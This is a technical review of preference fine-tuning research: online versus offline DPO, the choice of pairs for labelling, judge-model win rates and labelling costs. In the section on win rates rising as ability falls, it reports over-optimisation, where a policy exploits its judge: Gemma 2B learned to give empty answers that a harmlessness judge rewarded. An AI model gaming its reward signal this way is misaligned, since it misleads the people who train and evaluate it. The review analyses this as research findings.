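Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation that Tang and colleagues did not test. For many tasks, judging a response is simpler than writing a good one, so the labels may be enough to learn a simple rule for judging. Online training then only has to search among policies that are optimal under simple rules. In experiments on Reddit summaries, Swamy and colleagues used the same labels and DPO for both methods. They found evidence against better regularisation, easier optimisation or more varied data for the reward model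 as the sole explanation, though they could not rule out that each contributes.

### When good responses are rare

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) report in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that fresh responses help most when the starting policy rarely gives good ones. They trained language models on artificial rewards that depended only on length. In one task, the best responses were the shortest ones, which the starting policy rarely wrote. In another, the best length was the dataset's average of 203, which was already common.

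They varied how many responses the policy generated before each set of updates, from 64 to 256, and kept the size of each update at 64. In the task with short responses, training progressed faster with smaller batches, which kept the responses fresher. In the task with responses of average length, batch size made little difference. A reward model fitted to fixed labels scored all the responses, so this experiment again tests the effect of fresh responses, not fresh judgements.

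Some reuse of responses was harmless. PPO did about as well with eight updates per response as with one, probably because it ignores responses that have become too unlikely under the current policy. A method that trains only on the best of several samples did better with two updates than with one, but many more updates made it worse.

Tajwar and colleagues also tested how much it helps to make bad responses less likely. DPO makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one and can make the rejected one less likely, while supervised training on preferred responses only makes those responses more likely. On fixed data, DPO did much better than supervised training when short responses were best, and about the same when responses of average length were best.

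Lowering the probability of the rejected response also lowers that of the preferred one if the two are similar. In a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, DPO made both responses less likely, and the probability went to responses outside the data, which could be good or bad. In a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on pairs from models of different ability, preferred responses became more likely and rejected ones less likely. Sampling from the current policy complements lowering the probability of rejected responses, because the responses that gain probability then appear in the next batch. In the length experiments, on-policy DPO learned faster than offline DPO and ended with a better policy.

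The mathematics also shows a limit. Let π* be the target policy and η the learning rate, and suppose each response has its own adjustable score. Apart from a constant shared by all responses, one step changes log π(y) by

supervised training: η(π*(y) − π(y))

on-policy training: ηπ(y)[log(π*(y)/π(y)) + KL(π, π*)]

In the earlier example, where A, B and C start at 90%, 9% and 1%, the supervised changes with η = 1 are −0.77, 0.18 and 0.59. The on-policy changes are −0.30, 0.24 and 0.06. On-policy training raises B first because it hardly ever samples C. It can still reach rare responses if intermediate steps lead to them, as when a policy learns to write slightly shorter answers in each round.

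### New labels from a judge model

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested online AI feedback in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. They trained PaLM 2-XS, the smallest of the three Google models they used, on labels from PaLM 2-L, the largest. The offline versions used existing datasets with human labels instead. Three human raters scored the responses from 1 to 5. In the table, SLiC is a loss that stops pushing the two responses in a pair apart once the gap between them is large enough. The middle columns are percentages.

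| Task | Loss | Online preferred | Tie | Offline preferred | Quality, online | Quality, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | DPO | 63.7 | 28.6 | 7.7 | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| Summaries | IPO | 64.8 | 31.5 | 3.7 | 3.84 | 2.93 |
| Summaries | SLiC | 71.4 | 27.0 | 1.6 | 3.85 | 3.23 |
| Helpfulness | DPO | 58.6 | 21.2 | 20.2 | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmlessness | DPO | 60.3 | 35.9 | 3.8 | 4.41 | 3.57 |

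The published percentages for summaries correspond exactly to fractions with denominators of 91, 54 and 63, so the raters may have compared only about that many responses. Even so, 58 wins against 7 losses for DPO would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

The experiment changes both the responses and the labeller, and the results depend heavily on the labeller. On summaries, with Gemini Pro as the evaluator, online DPO beat offline DPO 82.1% of the time with labels from PaLM 2-L. It won 46.7% of the time with labels from the smaller PaLM 2-S and 35.8% with labels from PaLM 2-XS, the smallest of the three, so fresh responses did not make up for a weak labeller on this task. On the helpfulness task, however, a PaLM 2-S policy trained on labels from the weaker PaLM 2-XS still beat offline DPO 59.4% of the time.

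Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, found a similar confound in a common recipe, where GPT-3.5 writes the example answers for supervised training and GPT-4 then supplies the feedback. Almost all the improvement from the feedback stage came from GPT-4 being stronger than GPT-3.5. Supervised training on GPT-4's answers worked better than the existing two-stage recipes.

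One of Guo and colleagues' experiments comes closer to isolating the effect of fresh labels. They replaced PaLM 2-L in online DPO with a frozen reward model trained on AI feedback. Both versions used fresh responses, but the reward-model version won fewer than 30% of comparisons with the PaLM 2-L version. The reward model may have become less reliable as the policy changed, or it may have been less reliable than PaLM 2-L from the start.

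Direct labelling needs a very large number of labels. Online DPO overtook offline DPO after about 4,000 steps of 128 pairs, or 512,000 labels. Offline DPO began to get worse around step 3,500, so more passes over its fixed data would not have helped. But the experiment does not show how well offline DPO could have done with another 512,000 labels on responses from the starting policy.

### How fresh the responses need to be

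The policy that generates responses does not have to be updated at every step. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with DPO and copied its weights to the generating model every s steps. In online training s = 1, and in offline training the generating model remains the starting policy. A program checked the answers to mathematics problems, and a fixed reward model scored answers to ordinary user requests. The first two columns of results show the percentage of problems solved, and the last two show scores on chat benchmarks with different judges.

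| Training | s | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline | never | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online | 5 | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |

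In mathematics, responses up to 100 steps old worked as well as new ones, which agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that a little shuffling is harmless. In chat, the model trained with s = 10 nearly matched online training on AlpacaEval but was 7.4 points behind on Arena-Hard, and s = 100 was too unstable to use. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's reward with the average of a group, performed about as well as online DPO in mathematics and had mixed results in chat.

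The mathematics results are good evidence for using fresh responses because the checking program applies the same rule to every answer, however much the policy changes, but the experiments do not equalise total computation. Semi-online training can save time because many machines can generate responses in parallel while the generating model stays the same. Tajwar and colleagues found that on-policy DPO also compared well with offline methods by elapsed time on their length tasks. The next section returns to this question with Google DeepMind's 2026 comparison of offline, periodic and online training.

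*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a cheaper compromise, in which the developer generates one batch of responses from the model before training and mixes it with existing data. These responses are fresh only at the start of training, but the developer does not need to keep a judge available throughout.

### What a judge's win rate can show

A win rate from a judge model estimates how often that judge prefers one model's answers to a particular opponent's on particular prompts. With the 2,048 prompts that Tang and colleagues used, the standard error is at most 1.1 percentage points. Their judge had also relabelled the training pairs, so its preferences were correct by definition within the simulation, but people might have disagreed with them.

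In Guo and colleagues' tests on real tasks, Gemini Pro agreed with human preferences on 69% to 72% of pairs. If it made mistakes at random on 30% of pairs, a model that people always preferred would have a measured win rate of 70%. Yet online DPO's measured win rate against the starting policy was 95.2% on summaries. Either Gemini Pro is more reliable when the difference in quality is large, or it favours some property that training increased, such as length. The win rate alone cannot show which explanation is right.

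People preferred online DPO's summaries to offline DPO's in 78% of comparisons, counting each tie as half a win. The judge, Gemini Pro, gave a similar figure of 82.1%. Online DPO wrote longer summaries, but it also had the highest human ratings among summaries of similar length. Gemini Pro agreed less with human raters about the model trained on labels from PaLM 2-XS. It gave that model a win rate of only 35.8% against offline DPO, while human raters scored the two almost equally, at 3.41 and 3.46.

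The choice of judge can also change the measured size of an effect. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment, online DPO raised the AlpacaEval score by 56 points with the older GPT-4 judge and by 31 with GPT-4o. The same training on user requests lowered accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%, a loss not reflected in either chat score. Because a win rate measures how often answers are better, not how much better, many trivial improvements can outweigh a few serious mistakes.

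Some of the error comes from the form of the label. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) reports that AI judges agree with human preferences more often when they give numerical scores than when they choose between two responses.

### When another model's responses work better

Fresh responses can be worse than fixed ones if the model being trained is weak. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?*, trained three models with DPO for two rounds. The fixed responses came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with answers from several models, including GPT-4. Both kinds of pair used the same prompts and the same judge model, PairRM, so neither can explain the difference. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percent.

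| Source of responses | Llama 3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Fixed | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Current policy | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Fixed, then fixed | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Fixed, then current policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Current policy, then fixed | 36.4 | about 22 | 5.7 |
| Current policy, then current policy | 44.5 | about 19 | 5.6 |

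Llama 3, which had already been through Meta's post-training, gained more from its own responses in every round. Zephyr, which had been through only supervised training, gained more than twice as much from the fixed responses as from its own in the first round. After that, its own responses added 12.5 points, compared with 3.0 for more fixed data. Phi-2 did better with fixed responses throughout, but its scores changed so little that the result is weak evidence.

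Sun and colleagues conclude that models need diverse responses early and high-quality ones later. Stronger models can also supply the good responses that a weak policy's first batch would lack. But Tang and colleagues failed with responses from a much better policy, which shows that using a stronger model is not enough by itself. UltraFeedback pairs often contain answers of very different quality, whereas both responses in each of Tang and colleagues' pairs came from the same strong policy.

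*CroCo* (2026), a study of training in several languages, found that EuroLLM-9B did better when trained on its own responses than on a smaller model's. It improved in 10 of 14 settings with its own responses. With responses from aya-3B, it gained at most 1.7 points, and its scores often stayed flat or fell slightly. The paper attributes the difference to which model wrote the responses, not to their quality, arguing that the effect appears whichever other model supplies them. But this test used only a smaller model's responses, so it does not cover training on responses from stronger models, which helped Zephyr.

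## Experiments on chosen and random pairs

A developer who samples from the current policy can generate far more pairs than anyone will label. Experiments from 2026 gave conflicting results on whether it helps to choose among them. At Google DeepMind, Asghari and colleagues cut the number of labels by a factor of more than ten with a method that updates the model continuously and picks the most uncertain pairs. *Random Is Hard to Beat* found no consistent advantage over picking pairs at random. The two papers use different selection rules and use the labels for different purposes, which probably explains much of the conflict.

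Both build on work from 2024. Dwaracherla and colleagues showed that choosing pairs by uncertainty can improve a reward model considerably, but they didn't update the language model. Muldrew and colleagues chose pairs for DPO by entropy and margin. SEA, a method from Liu, Chen and colleagues, chose data for training the policy using an ensemble's uncertainty about rewards. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier work of this kind achieved gains of two to five times, on a narrower range of prompts than theirs.

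### Google DeepMind's four training schemes

Asghari and colleagues tested four schemes, starting from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had been through supervised training but no preference training. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human labelers, drawing each label at random with the Bradley–Terry probability. It later compared the trained model's answers with the original model's on 1,000 new prompts.

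| Scheme | Source of responses | Updates | Pair sent for labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy | Once, after all the labels | Two samples |
| Periodic | Latest retrained policy | From scratch every 25,600 labels | Two samples |
| Online | Current policy | After every 64 labels | Random two of sixteen |
| Uncertainty-guided | Current policy | After every 64 labels | Most uncertain two of sixteen |

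The fourth scheme adds an ensemble of 100 small networks to the reward model to measure uncertainty. They all take the same features from the 9-billion-parameter network as input, so they increase its size by less than 5%. Each member is the sum of two parts, one with fixed random weights and one trained on the labels. The trained parts learn to compensate for the random ones on responses like those in the data. On unfamiliar responses, the random parts still affect the outputs, so the members disagree.

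Sixteen responses make 120 pairs. For each pair, every member of the ensemble predicts the probability that the first response wins, and the pair whose predictions have the largest variance goes to the simulator. The ensemble is used only to choose pairs, and the policy trains on scores from a separate, single reward estimate. One prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative. Before any training, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral."

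The uncertainty-guided scheme needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues saved the offline policy every 160 steps and kept the version that did best on test prompts, so over-training does not explain the weak offline result.

### How much came from choosing pairs

The plain online scheme also generates sixteen responses per prompt, so comparing it with the uncertainty-guided scheme shows the effect of choosing the pair. The uncertainty-guided scheme also has a larger reward head, but Asghari and colleagues found that a larger head did not help the other schemes. Periodic and online training did much better than offline training, and choosing pairs by uncertainty improved on both. The paper presents the win rates only as curves, so the contributions of online updating and pair choice can't be separated exactly.

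Online training differs from offline training in more than the freshness of its responses. For each prompt, the offline policy learns from one random pair. The online policy learns from the labelled pair and from the responses with the highest and lowest estimated rewards among the sixteen. After each batch of labels, it also trains on sixteen responses to each of 64 further unlabelled prompts. Online training therefore generates about 32 responses per label, against four for offline training. It needed 20,000 labels and roughly 640,000 responses to reach the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000 labels and roughly 800,000 responses, so it saved labels without generating more text.

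Periodic training would test the effect of fresh responses more cleanly because it uses the offline recipe throughout. But it is identical to offline training for the first 25,600 labels, so it can't help explain the comparison at 20,000 labels.

Asghari and colleagues also project that 1 million labels under the uncertainty-guided scheme would match 1 billion offline, a gain of 1,000 times. They fitted the win rate after n labels with the curve

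w(n) = 1 − ½(n/a)^(−b)

and estimated a and b separately for the two schemes. If two curves of this form have different values of b, the ratio between the numbers of labels they need grows without limit. A gain of ten at 20,000 labels and 1,000 at 1 million implies that b is about 2.2 times as large for the uncertainty-guided scheme. The experiment stopped at 200,000 labels, so the projection extends one curve to five times the observed range and the other to 5,000 times.

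The formula also lets the win rate approach 100%. On the question about positive or negative comments, the original model may already give the best possible answer, in which case training can't raise the win probability above 50%. If one prompt in ten is like this, the average can't exceed 95%. The true curves probably flatten, and the projected ratio depends on where. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review, accepts the gain within the simulator but is similarly cautious about the projection, because all the evidence comes from one simulator, with no new human labels.

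### Collapse during online training

In earlier online methods, the win rate rises for a while and then drops sharply. A developer can go back to a version saved before the drop, or lower the learning rate to delay it. Asghari and colleagues tried both and ended with a lower win rate than their own method reached. They instead added a small positive number ε, which they call an affirmative nudge, to the training signal. For a response Y compared with Y′, the signal becomes

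p − ½ + ε

where p is the reward model's estimate of the chance that Y wins. A positive signal makes Y more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

Each pair enters the update in both orders. If p is 0.7 and there is no nudge, the better response gets a signal of 0.2 and the worse one gets −0.2. With a nudge of ε = 0.05, chosen here for illustration, they get 0.25 and −0.15. The update still pushes the better response up and the worse one down, but it pushes harder on the better one.

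The paper does not explain why this prevents the collapse. In the textbook version of this type of training, adding a constant to every signal makes no difference on average. Responses that the policy gives often get more pushes, but they also need more to keep the same probability, so the effects cancel. Here, the responses contain only tokens that were among the five most likely at their step, but the update changes the probabilities of all tokens. Adding the constant therefore tends to move probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones. That may be enough to stop the text from degenerating, since repeatedly pushing down rejected responses can move probability to text that nobody has sampled or judged.

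The nudge also increased online training's lead over offline training, since online training would otherwise have had to stop early or proceed more slowly.

### Random choice with the same number of labels

*Random Is Hard to Beat* compared active and random selection of pairs in online DPO, with the same prompts, starting model and number of labels for both. The active rule, which is similar to that of Muldrew and colleagues, first picks high-entropy prompts and then picks the pairs with the largest implied margin.

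The four models had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, and the tasks were harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The judges included DeBERTa, a weak reward model; Skywork, a strong one; Beaver, which specialises in safety; and three sizes of GPT-5. In each setting, the same judge labelled the training pairs and measured the win rate against the starting policy. The paper also reports the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, as a check for side effects. The following table shows seven of the 27 settings, averaged over three runs, with win rates in percent and changes in accuracy in percentage points.

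| Task, judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma 2B | 54.9 | 75.9 | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Qwen3 1.7B | 97.9 | 96.7 | −5.3 | −2.1 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3 1.7B | 85.1 | 66.4 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork | Llama 3.2 3B | 92.5 | 72.0 | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| Instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5 7B | 54.7 | 49.0 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
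| Instructions, DeBERTa | Llama 3.2 3B | 80.7 | 43.9 | +1.1 | −9.4 |
| Instructions, Skywork | Qwen3 1.7B | 42.6 | 61.5 | −9.4 | −9.5 |

Active choice had the higher average win rate in ten of the 27 settings. In nine of those ten, its lead was smaller than the standard deviation of at least one of the two methods. Random choice led in the other 17, including all six with a GPT-5 judge, and in 13 of the 17 its lead exceeded both standard deviations. Three runs give only a rough idea of the spread, but this particular rule for active choice often seems to have lowered the win rate, which is less favourable than the paper's conclusion that active choice offers little or no benefit.

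One cycle of generating, selecting and training also took about 20 times as long with active choice (181 seconds) as with random choice (9 seconds). Most of that extra time is avoidable. In the DeepMind experiment, both online schemes generate the same sixteen responses, so the only extra work in choosing a pair is running the small ensemble networks.

The paper tested only one active rule and used models with at most 7 billion parameters. Model size is unlikely to explain its disagreement with Asghari and colleagues, whose model was only slightly larger.

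### Win rates that rise as ability falls

Researchers call it over-optimisation when a policy learns to exploit a judge's errors. *Random Is Hard to Beat* reports an extreme case in which Gemma 2B was trained for harmlessness with Beaver as the judge. At the start, its answers to 16 test prompts averaged 206 characters. The average fell to 97 after 100 steps and to 4 after 300, and from step 500 all 16 answers were empty. By then the win rate was above 70%, presumably because an empty answer contains nothing harmful. When asked what naphthalene does, a Llama model trained with DeBERTa as the judge replied with a remark about a presidential election.

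Some of the damage does not show up in the win rate. In the second row of the table, random choice reached a win rate of almost 98%, but benchmark accuracy fell by 5.3 points. The standard deviation was only 1.5 points, so a single bad run does not explain the loss.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* suggests that active choice may protect fragile models from such failures. With Gemma 2B and Beaver, accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points under random choice, with a standard deviation of 15.9, and hardly changed under active choice. That mean and standard deviation are consistent with one run losing about 28 points and two losing almost nothing. On the instruction task with DeBERTa, however, the large loss occurred under active choice. Across all 27 settings, average accuracy fell by more than nine points in six settings under random choice and in three under active choice. If each of these drops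 reflects one failed run out of three, random choice failed in six of 81 runs and active choice in three of 81, which is weak evidence of protection.

The win rate rose during this kind of collapse, whereas the collapse that the affirmative nudge prevents was detectable because the simulator's win rate fell. Asghari and colleagues report only win rates from the simulator that supplied the labels, so their results would not show a loss of ability that those win rates miss. Their simulator was much larger than the policy, which should make it harder to exploit than DeBERTa.

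### Choosing pairs with a large predicted gap

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of choosing pairs for a fixed dataset. Thirty open models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, answered about 60,000 prompts. For each prompt, a selection rule picked two of the thirty answers, and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model scored them to decide which was better. An ensemble of 20 small networks estimated the rewards and their uncertainty, and learned from the labels as they came in.

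Two of the rules are new, and both look for pairs in which one response is much better than the other. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws a random plausible reward for each response and picks the response with the highest, then draws again and picks the response with the lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one response has the highest plausible chance of beating the other. Both rules account for uncertainty, so they can still select a response with few similar examples in the data.

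Melikidze and colleagues then trained two models on each dataset, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 policy with DPO and a separate reward model. In the table, the judge's scores run from 1 to 5. The last two columns show gains over the untrained model in percentage points. The first of these is the policy's average gain across four benchmarks, and the second is the reward model's gain on RewardBench 2.

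| Rule | Score of preferred response | Score of rejected response | DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 4.52 | 3.56 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain preference (InfoMax) | 3.67 | 3.16 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two likely winners (double Thompson sampling) | 4.86 | 4.58 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Best and worst of all thirty | 4.93 | 1.61 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Always the same large and small Qwen models | 4.55 | 2.92 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
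| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

The four rules with large gaps did far better than the rest with DPO. Finding the best and worst of thirty responses requires the judge to score all of them, whereas DRTS and DeltaUCB need two scores per prompt. Always comparing the same two Qwen models needs no judge, since the larger model's answer counts as the better one, but its data produced a poor reward model. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave better policies than 60,000 random pairs.

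AlpacaEval 2.0 contributes most of the average gain, but DRTS also gained 8.3 points on the other three benchmarks, compared with 3.6 for random pairs. The advantage with DPO also held on three other sets of prompts.

The advantage is less certain for reward models. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds, DRTS gained an average of 27.7 points on RewardBench 2 and DeltaUCB gained 28.2, about the same as the single result for random pairs. With DPO, the two methods gained 11.4 and 10.1 points, still well ahead of random pairs. The repeats may have scored lower than the main results because the researchers had tuned the selection settings on the benchmarks themselves, separately for policies and reward models.

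The benefit also depends on the training loss. DRTS beat random pairs by 8.1 points with DPO but by 3.5 with IPO, the loss that trains towards a fixed gap. With SimPO, a variant of DPO that adjusts for length and does not use the starting policy, the lead was 1.5 points, no more than the standard deviation between training runs. Part of the benefit of a large gap is therefore specific to DPO.

The rule also depends on a varied set of candidates. In another test, DRTS gained 11.2 points with candidates from all thirty models and 9.0 with candidates from the five largest and five smallest, but only 1.7 with candidates from the fifteen largest. When nearly all the answers are good, the best and worst differ little.

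### Improving the reward estimate or the policy

DeepMind's rule and InfoMax both select the pair whose preference is most uncertain. DeepMind's rule produced the best policy in its experiment, while InfoMax produced one of the worst in its own. How the label is used afterwards probably explains much of the difference.

In the DeepMind scheme, labels train the reward model, and the policy learns from the reward model's scores, many of which are for responses that nobody labelled. Labelling a pair of poor answers can therefore be useful if it corrects the reward model. DPO instead trains the policy on the labelled responses themselves. InfoMax mostly selected answers from small, older models, whose quality varied unpredictably. Its preferred responses scored 3.67 on average, compared with 4.52 for random pairs, and DPO then trained the policy to favour these lower-scoring responses.

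The other prompt sets in Melikidze and colleagues' experiment give this account some support. With DPO, InfoMax did worse than random pairs on all four sets. With reward models, it did 1.9 to 3.1 points better on three sets but 5.4 points worse on the fourth. The researchers treat differences below 2 points on this benchmark as noise, so the evidence that uncertain pairs help a reward model is much weaker than the evidence that they harm DPO. InfoMax did even more harm with IPO, where it reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems from 75.8% to 0.1%.

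Zhao and Jun tested their rule for choosing pairs to label, which concentrates on pairs whose better response is still in doubt. They used the labels to train a small reward head on top of a frozen Gemma 2 model. The head then picked the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. It picked better responses when trained on pairs chosen by their rule than on pairs chosen by other active rules, though the lead over D-optimal design was fairly small. Zhao and Jun did not train a policy on the labelled pairs, so it did not matter whether those pairs contained good answers.

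*Random Is Hard to Beat* used DPO without a separate reward model, so its result is less surprising by this account. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from labels. Their best version did somewhat better than offline training but much worse than online training with a reward model. One could test this explanation by running DeepMind's rule and the entropy-and-margin rule in the same training loop, once with a reward model and once with DPO.

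A more accurate reward model does not always lead to a better policy. Melikidze and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model as their labeller. It scored 83.9% on RewardBench 2, compared with 74.4% for the Qwen judge, yet the policies trained on its labels were significantly worse.

### Which uncertainty the rules measure

Entropy and implied margin, the two quantities in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, do not measure uncertainty about the reward. The implied margin is only a prediction of the reward gap, and in Tang and colleagues' experiments, policies trained online predicted preferences no better than chance. *Random Is Hard to Beat* defines both quantities without adjusting for length, so both tend to favour prompts with long answers. Selecting the pairs with the largest margins may therefore mean choosing them for reasons unrelated to quality.

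Ensembles can also give misleading uncertainty estimates. Because labels reveal only differences between rewards, each member's rewards can drift up or down together. If one member gives two responses rewards of 1 and 0 and another gives them 11 and 10, they agree completely about the preference, but the standard deviation of each response's reward is about 7. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty estimates in reward models, warns that practitioners often overlook this problem and get poorly calibrated estimates as a result. A penalty that keeps each member's rewards centred near zero fixes it. A second penalty keeps each member close to its random starting point, so that the members don't all converge on the same answer.

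Melikidze and colleagues use both penalties, but centring doesn't remove a related weakness in their version of InfoMax, which calculates a reward range for each response separately and combines the extremes. Suppose one ensemble member gives both responses a reward of 0 and another gives both a reward of 2. Each member predicts a tie, so the variance of the predicted preference is zero and DeepMind's rule would ignore the pair. With ranges of one standard deviation, InfoMax would put the plausible win rate between 6% and 94% and might select the pair. InfoMax could therefore treat two similar answers of unknown quality as an informative comparison, which may be another reason it did worse than DeepMind's rule.

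### Prompts, candidates and baselines

Asghari and colleagues label one pair for every prompt under every scheme, so choosing pairs never reduces the variety of prompts. They leave the choice of prompts to future work. The rule in *Random Is Hard to Beat* discards prompts with low entropy before choosing pairs, and the paper suggests that random choice does well because it provides variety with almost no overhead. Its experiments do not separate the two steps, so the loss could come from the choice of prompts, the choice of pairs, or both.

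The source of the candidates also limits what a rule can achieve. Responses from one policy usually vary much less in quality than responses from thirty models of very different sizes. The poor result with the fifteen largest models suggests that DRTS and DeltaUCB would lose much of their advantage if all responses came from a single well-trained policy. Melikidze and colleagues did not test this. Their results apply most directly to developers building a dataset from other models' answers.

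Finally, the two main results use different baselines. DeepMind's tenfold saving is relative to offline training, so it includes the benefit of updating the model online. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, random choice already has that benefit, because both methods use labels on the current policy's responses. The corresponding comparison in the DeepMind experiment is between uncertainty-guided and plain online training. Choosing pairs still helped there, but the saving was smaller than tenfold.

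## Human labels, model judges and total cost

Halving the number of labels by choosing pairs carefully can save thousands of dollars if people supply the labels, but if a model supplies them, choosing the pairs may cost more than it saves. Developers who collect labels in rounds also pay for retraining and spend time waiting, and their labels become less useful as the policy changes.

### Repeated collection at Anthropic and Meta

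*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a loop that Anthropic ran for about five weeks. Crowdworkers chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model and chose the more helpful of two responses at each turn. Roughly once a week, Anthropic added the new comparisons to the old ones, fitted a new reward model and used it to train a new policy. The loop added 22,000 comparisons to the 44,000 Anthropic already had from an early model and the 52,000 from a version that usually picked the best of sixteen samples. Training makes a policy's responses less varied, so Anthropic had several versions answer the crowdworkers at the same time.

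Most accounts of this kind are observational because teams change many things between versions, but Anthropic also ran a controlled test. It trained two policies with the same settings, each on about 44,000 comparisons. One dataset came entirely from the early model, and the other had about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so the gain did not come from having more labels. But only a third of the second dataset came from the weekly loop, and the test can't separate the loop's effect from that of the best-of-sixteen data. The two runs also trained on different prompts.

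*Llama 2* (2023) reports a larger effort by Meta, with 1.4 million comparisons collected in weekly batches. Lambert counts 14 stages, or about 100,000 comparisons per stage. Meta trained five successive versions of its chat model and collected new labels before each one, because a reward model can quickly become less accurate when the policy's responses change. Reward models became more accurate as Meta trained them on more of this data, and their accuracy had not levelled off by the end. It is less clear how much the later batches improved the chat model, because Meta also changed its training method between versions.

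Using only recent data caused a different problem. When Meta trained the third version only on responses from the second, the model became worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best responses from all earlier versions fixed this. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a compromise over six rounds of collection, in which the reward model was trained on every label so far, while DPO used only the latest batches.

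*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a more detailed account that Meta has since published, describes 15 versions of the model behind user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released eight of them after the public launch in July 2024, and tested each for seven days on randomly chosen users. Seven of the eight increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they used them when they did. Fresh labels were only one of the changes between versions. For example, letting users ask for images increased how regularly people used the characters by 1.7%. Engagement is also a commercial goal, and more engaging replies are not necessarily better.

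One of Meta's tests did isolate a single change. Two policies started from the same model, but one trained on conversation histories from users' chats with the latest version and the other on histories from chats with older versions. The recent histories led to 10.6% more use per active user and 1.6% more regular use. This is evidence from real users for the benefit of fresh contexts, which REFUEL had measured with simulated users, but the test did not measure the value of fresh labels.

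### A cost formula

The cost of a run is roughly

labels × (label price + generation + selection) + rounds × (retraining + delay)

Generation is the cost of sampling the responses needed for one label, and selection is the cost of choosing which pair to label. Delay is what the developer loses by waiting for a batch.

Suppose random pairs would require 1,000 labels, and a selection rule halves that number but adds $0.10 to the cost of each label. With human labels at $5 each, the rule cuts the total from $5,000 to 500 × $5.10 = $2,550. With a judge model at $0.01 per label, the rule raises the total from $10 to 500 × $0.11 = $55. These totals exclude generation and the cost of rounds.

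More generally, if a rule reduces the number of labels to a fraction f, it saves money when

(label price + generation) × (1 − f) > selection × f

If generation is free and selection costs $0.10 per labeled pair, a rule that halves the number of labels needed (f = ½) saves money when a label costs more than $0.10. If the rule saves only a tenth of the labels, a label must cost more than $0.90. If the rule does no better than random choice, as *Random Is Hard to Beat* often found, it never saves money.

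Rounds change the picture. Suppose retraining costs $100 per round, and waiting for people costs another $200.

| Labels from | Random pairs, one round | Random pairs, five rounds | Selected pairs, five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, $5 each | $5,300 | $6,500 | $4,050 |
| Judge model, $0.01 each | $110 | $510 | $555 |

With human labels, selection still saves money, but half of the saving disappears if the rule needs five rounds where random choice would need one. With a judge model, retraining accounts for most of the cost, so using fewer rounds saves far more than using fewer labels.

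The prices in this example are assumptions. Actual prices per comparison are hard to find. Lambert puts a smaller six-week contract at about $500,000. At $5 each, that would buy 100,000 comparisons, about as many as in an average Llama 2 batch. Buyers often have to discard more of the early batches because of poor quality. If a fifth of all labels are unusable, the price of a usable one rises from $5 to $6.25.

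Labels from experts cost more. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), lawyers made 1,530 comparisons and scored 1,539 answers against lists of criteria. *JudgmentBench* values this work at about $48,500, or $16 per judgement, at rates of $125 or $1,000 an hour, although many of the lawyers worked for free. Comparisons took less than half as long as scoring, so if the same mix of lawyers did both, a comparison cost less than $11. A label from a model judge would cost $0.01 if the model read 2,000 tokens at $5 per million, and more if it reasoned at length before answering.

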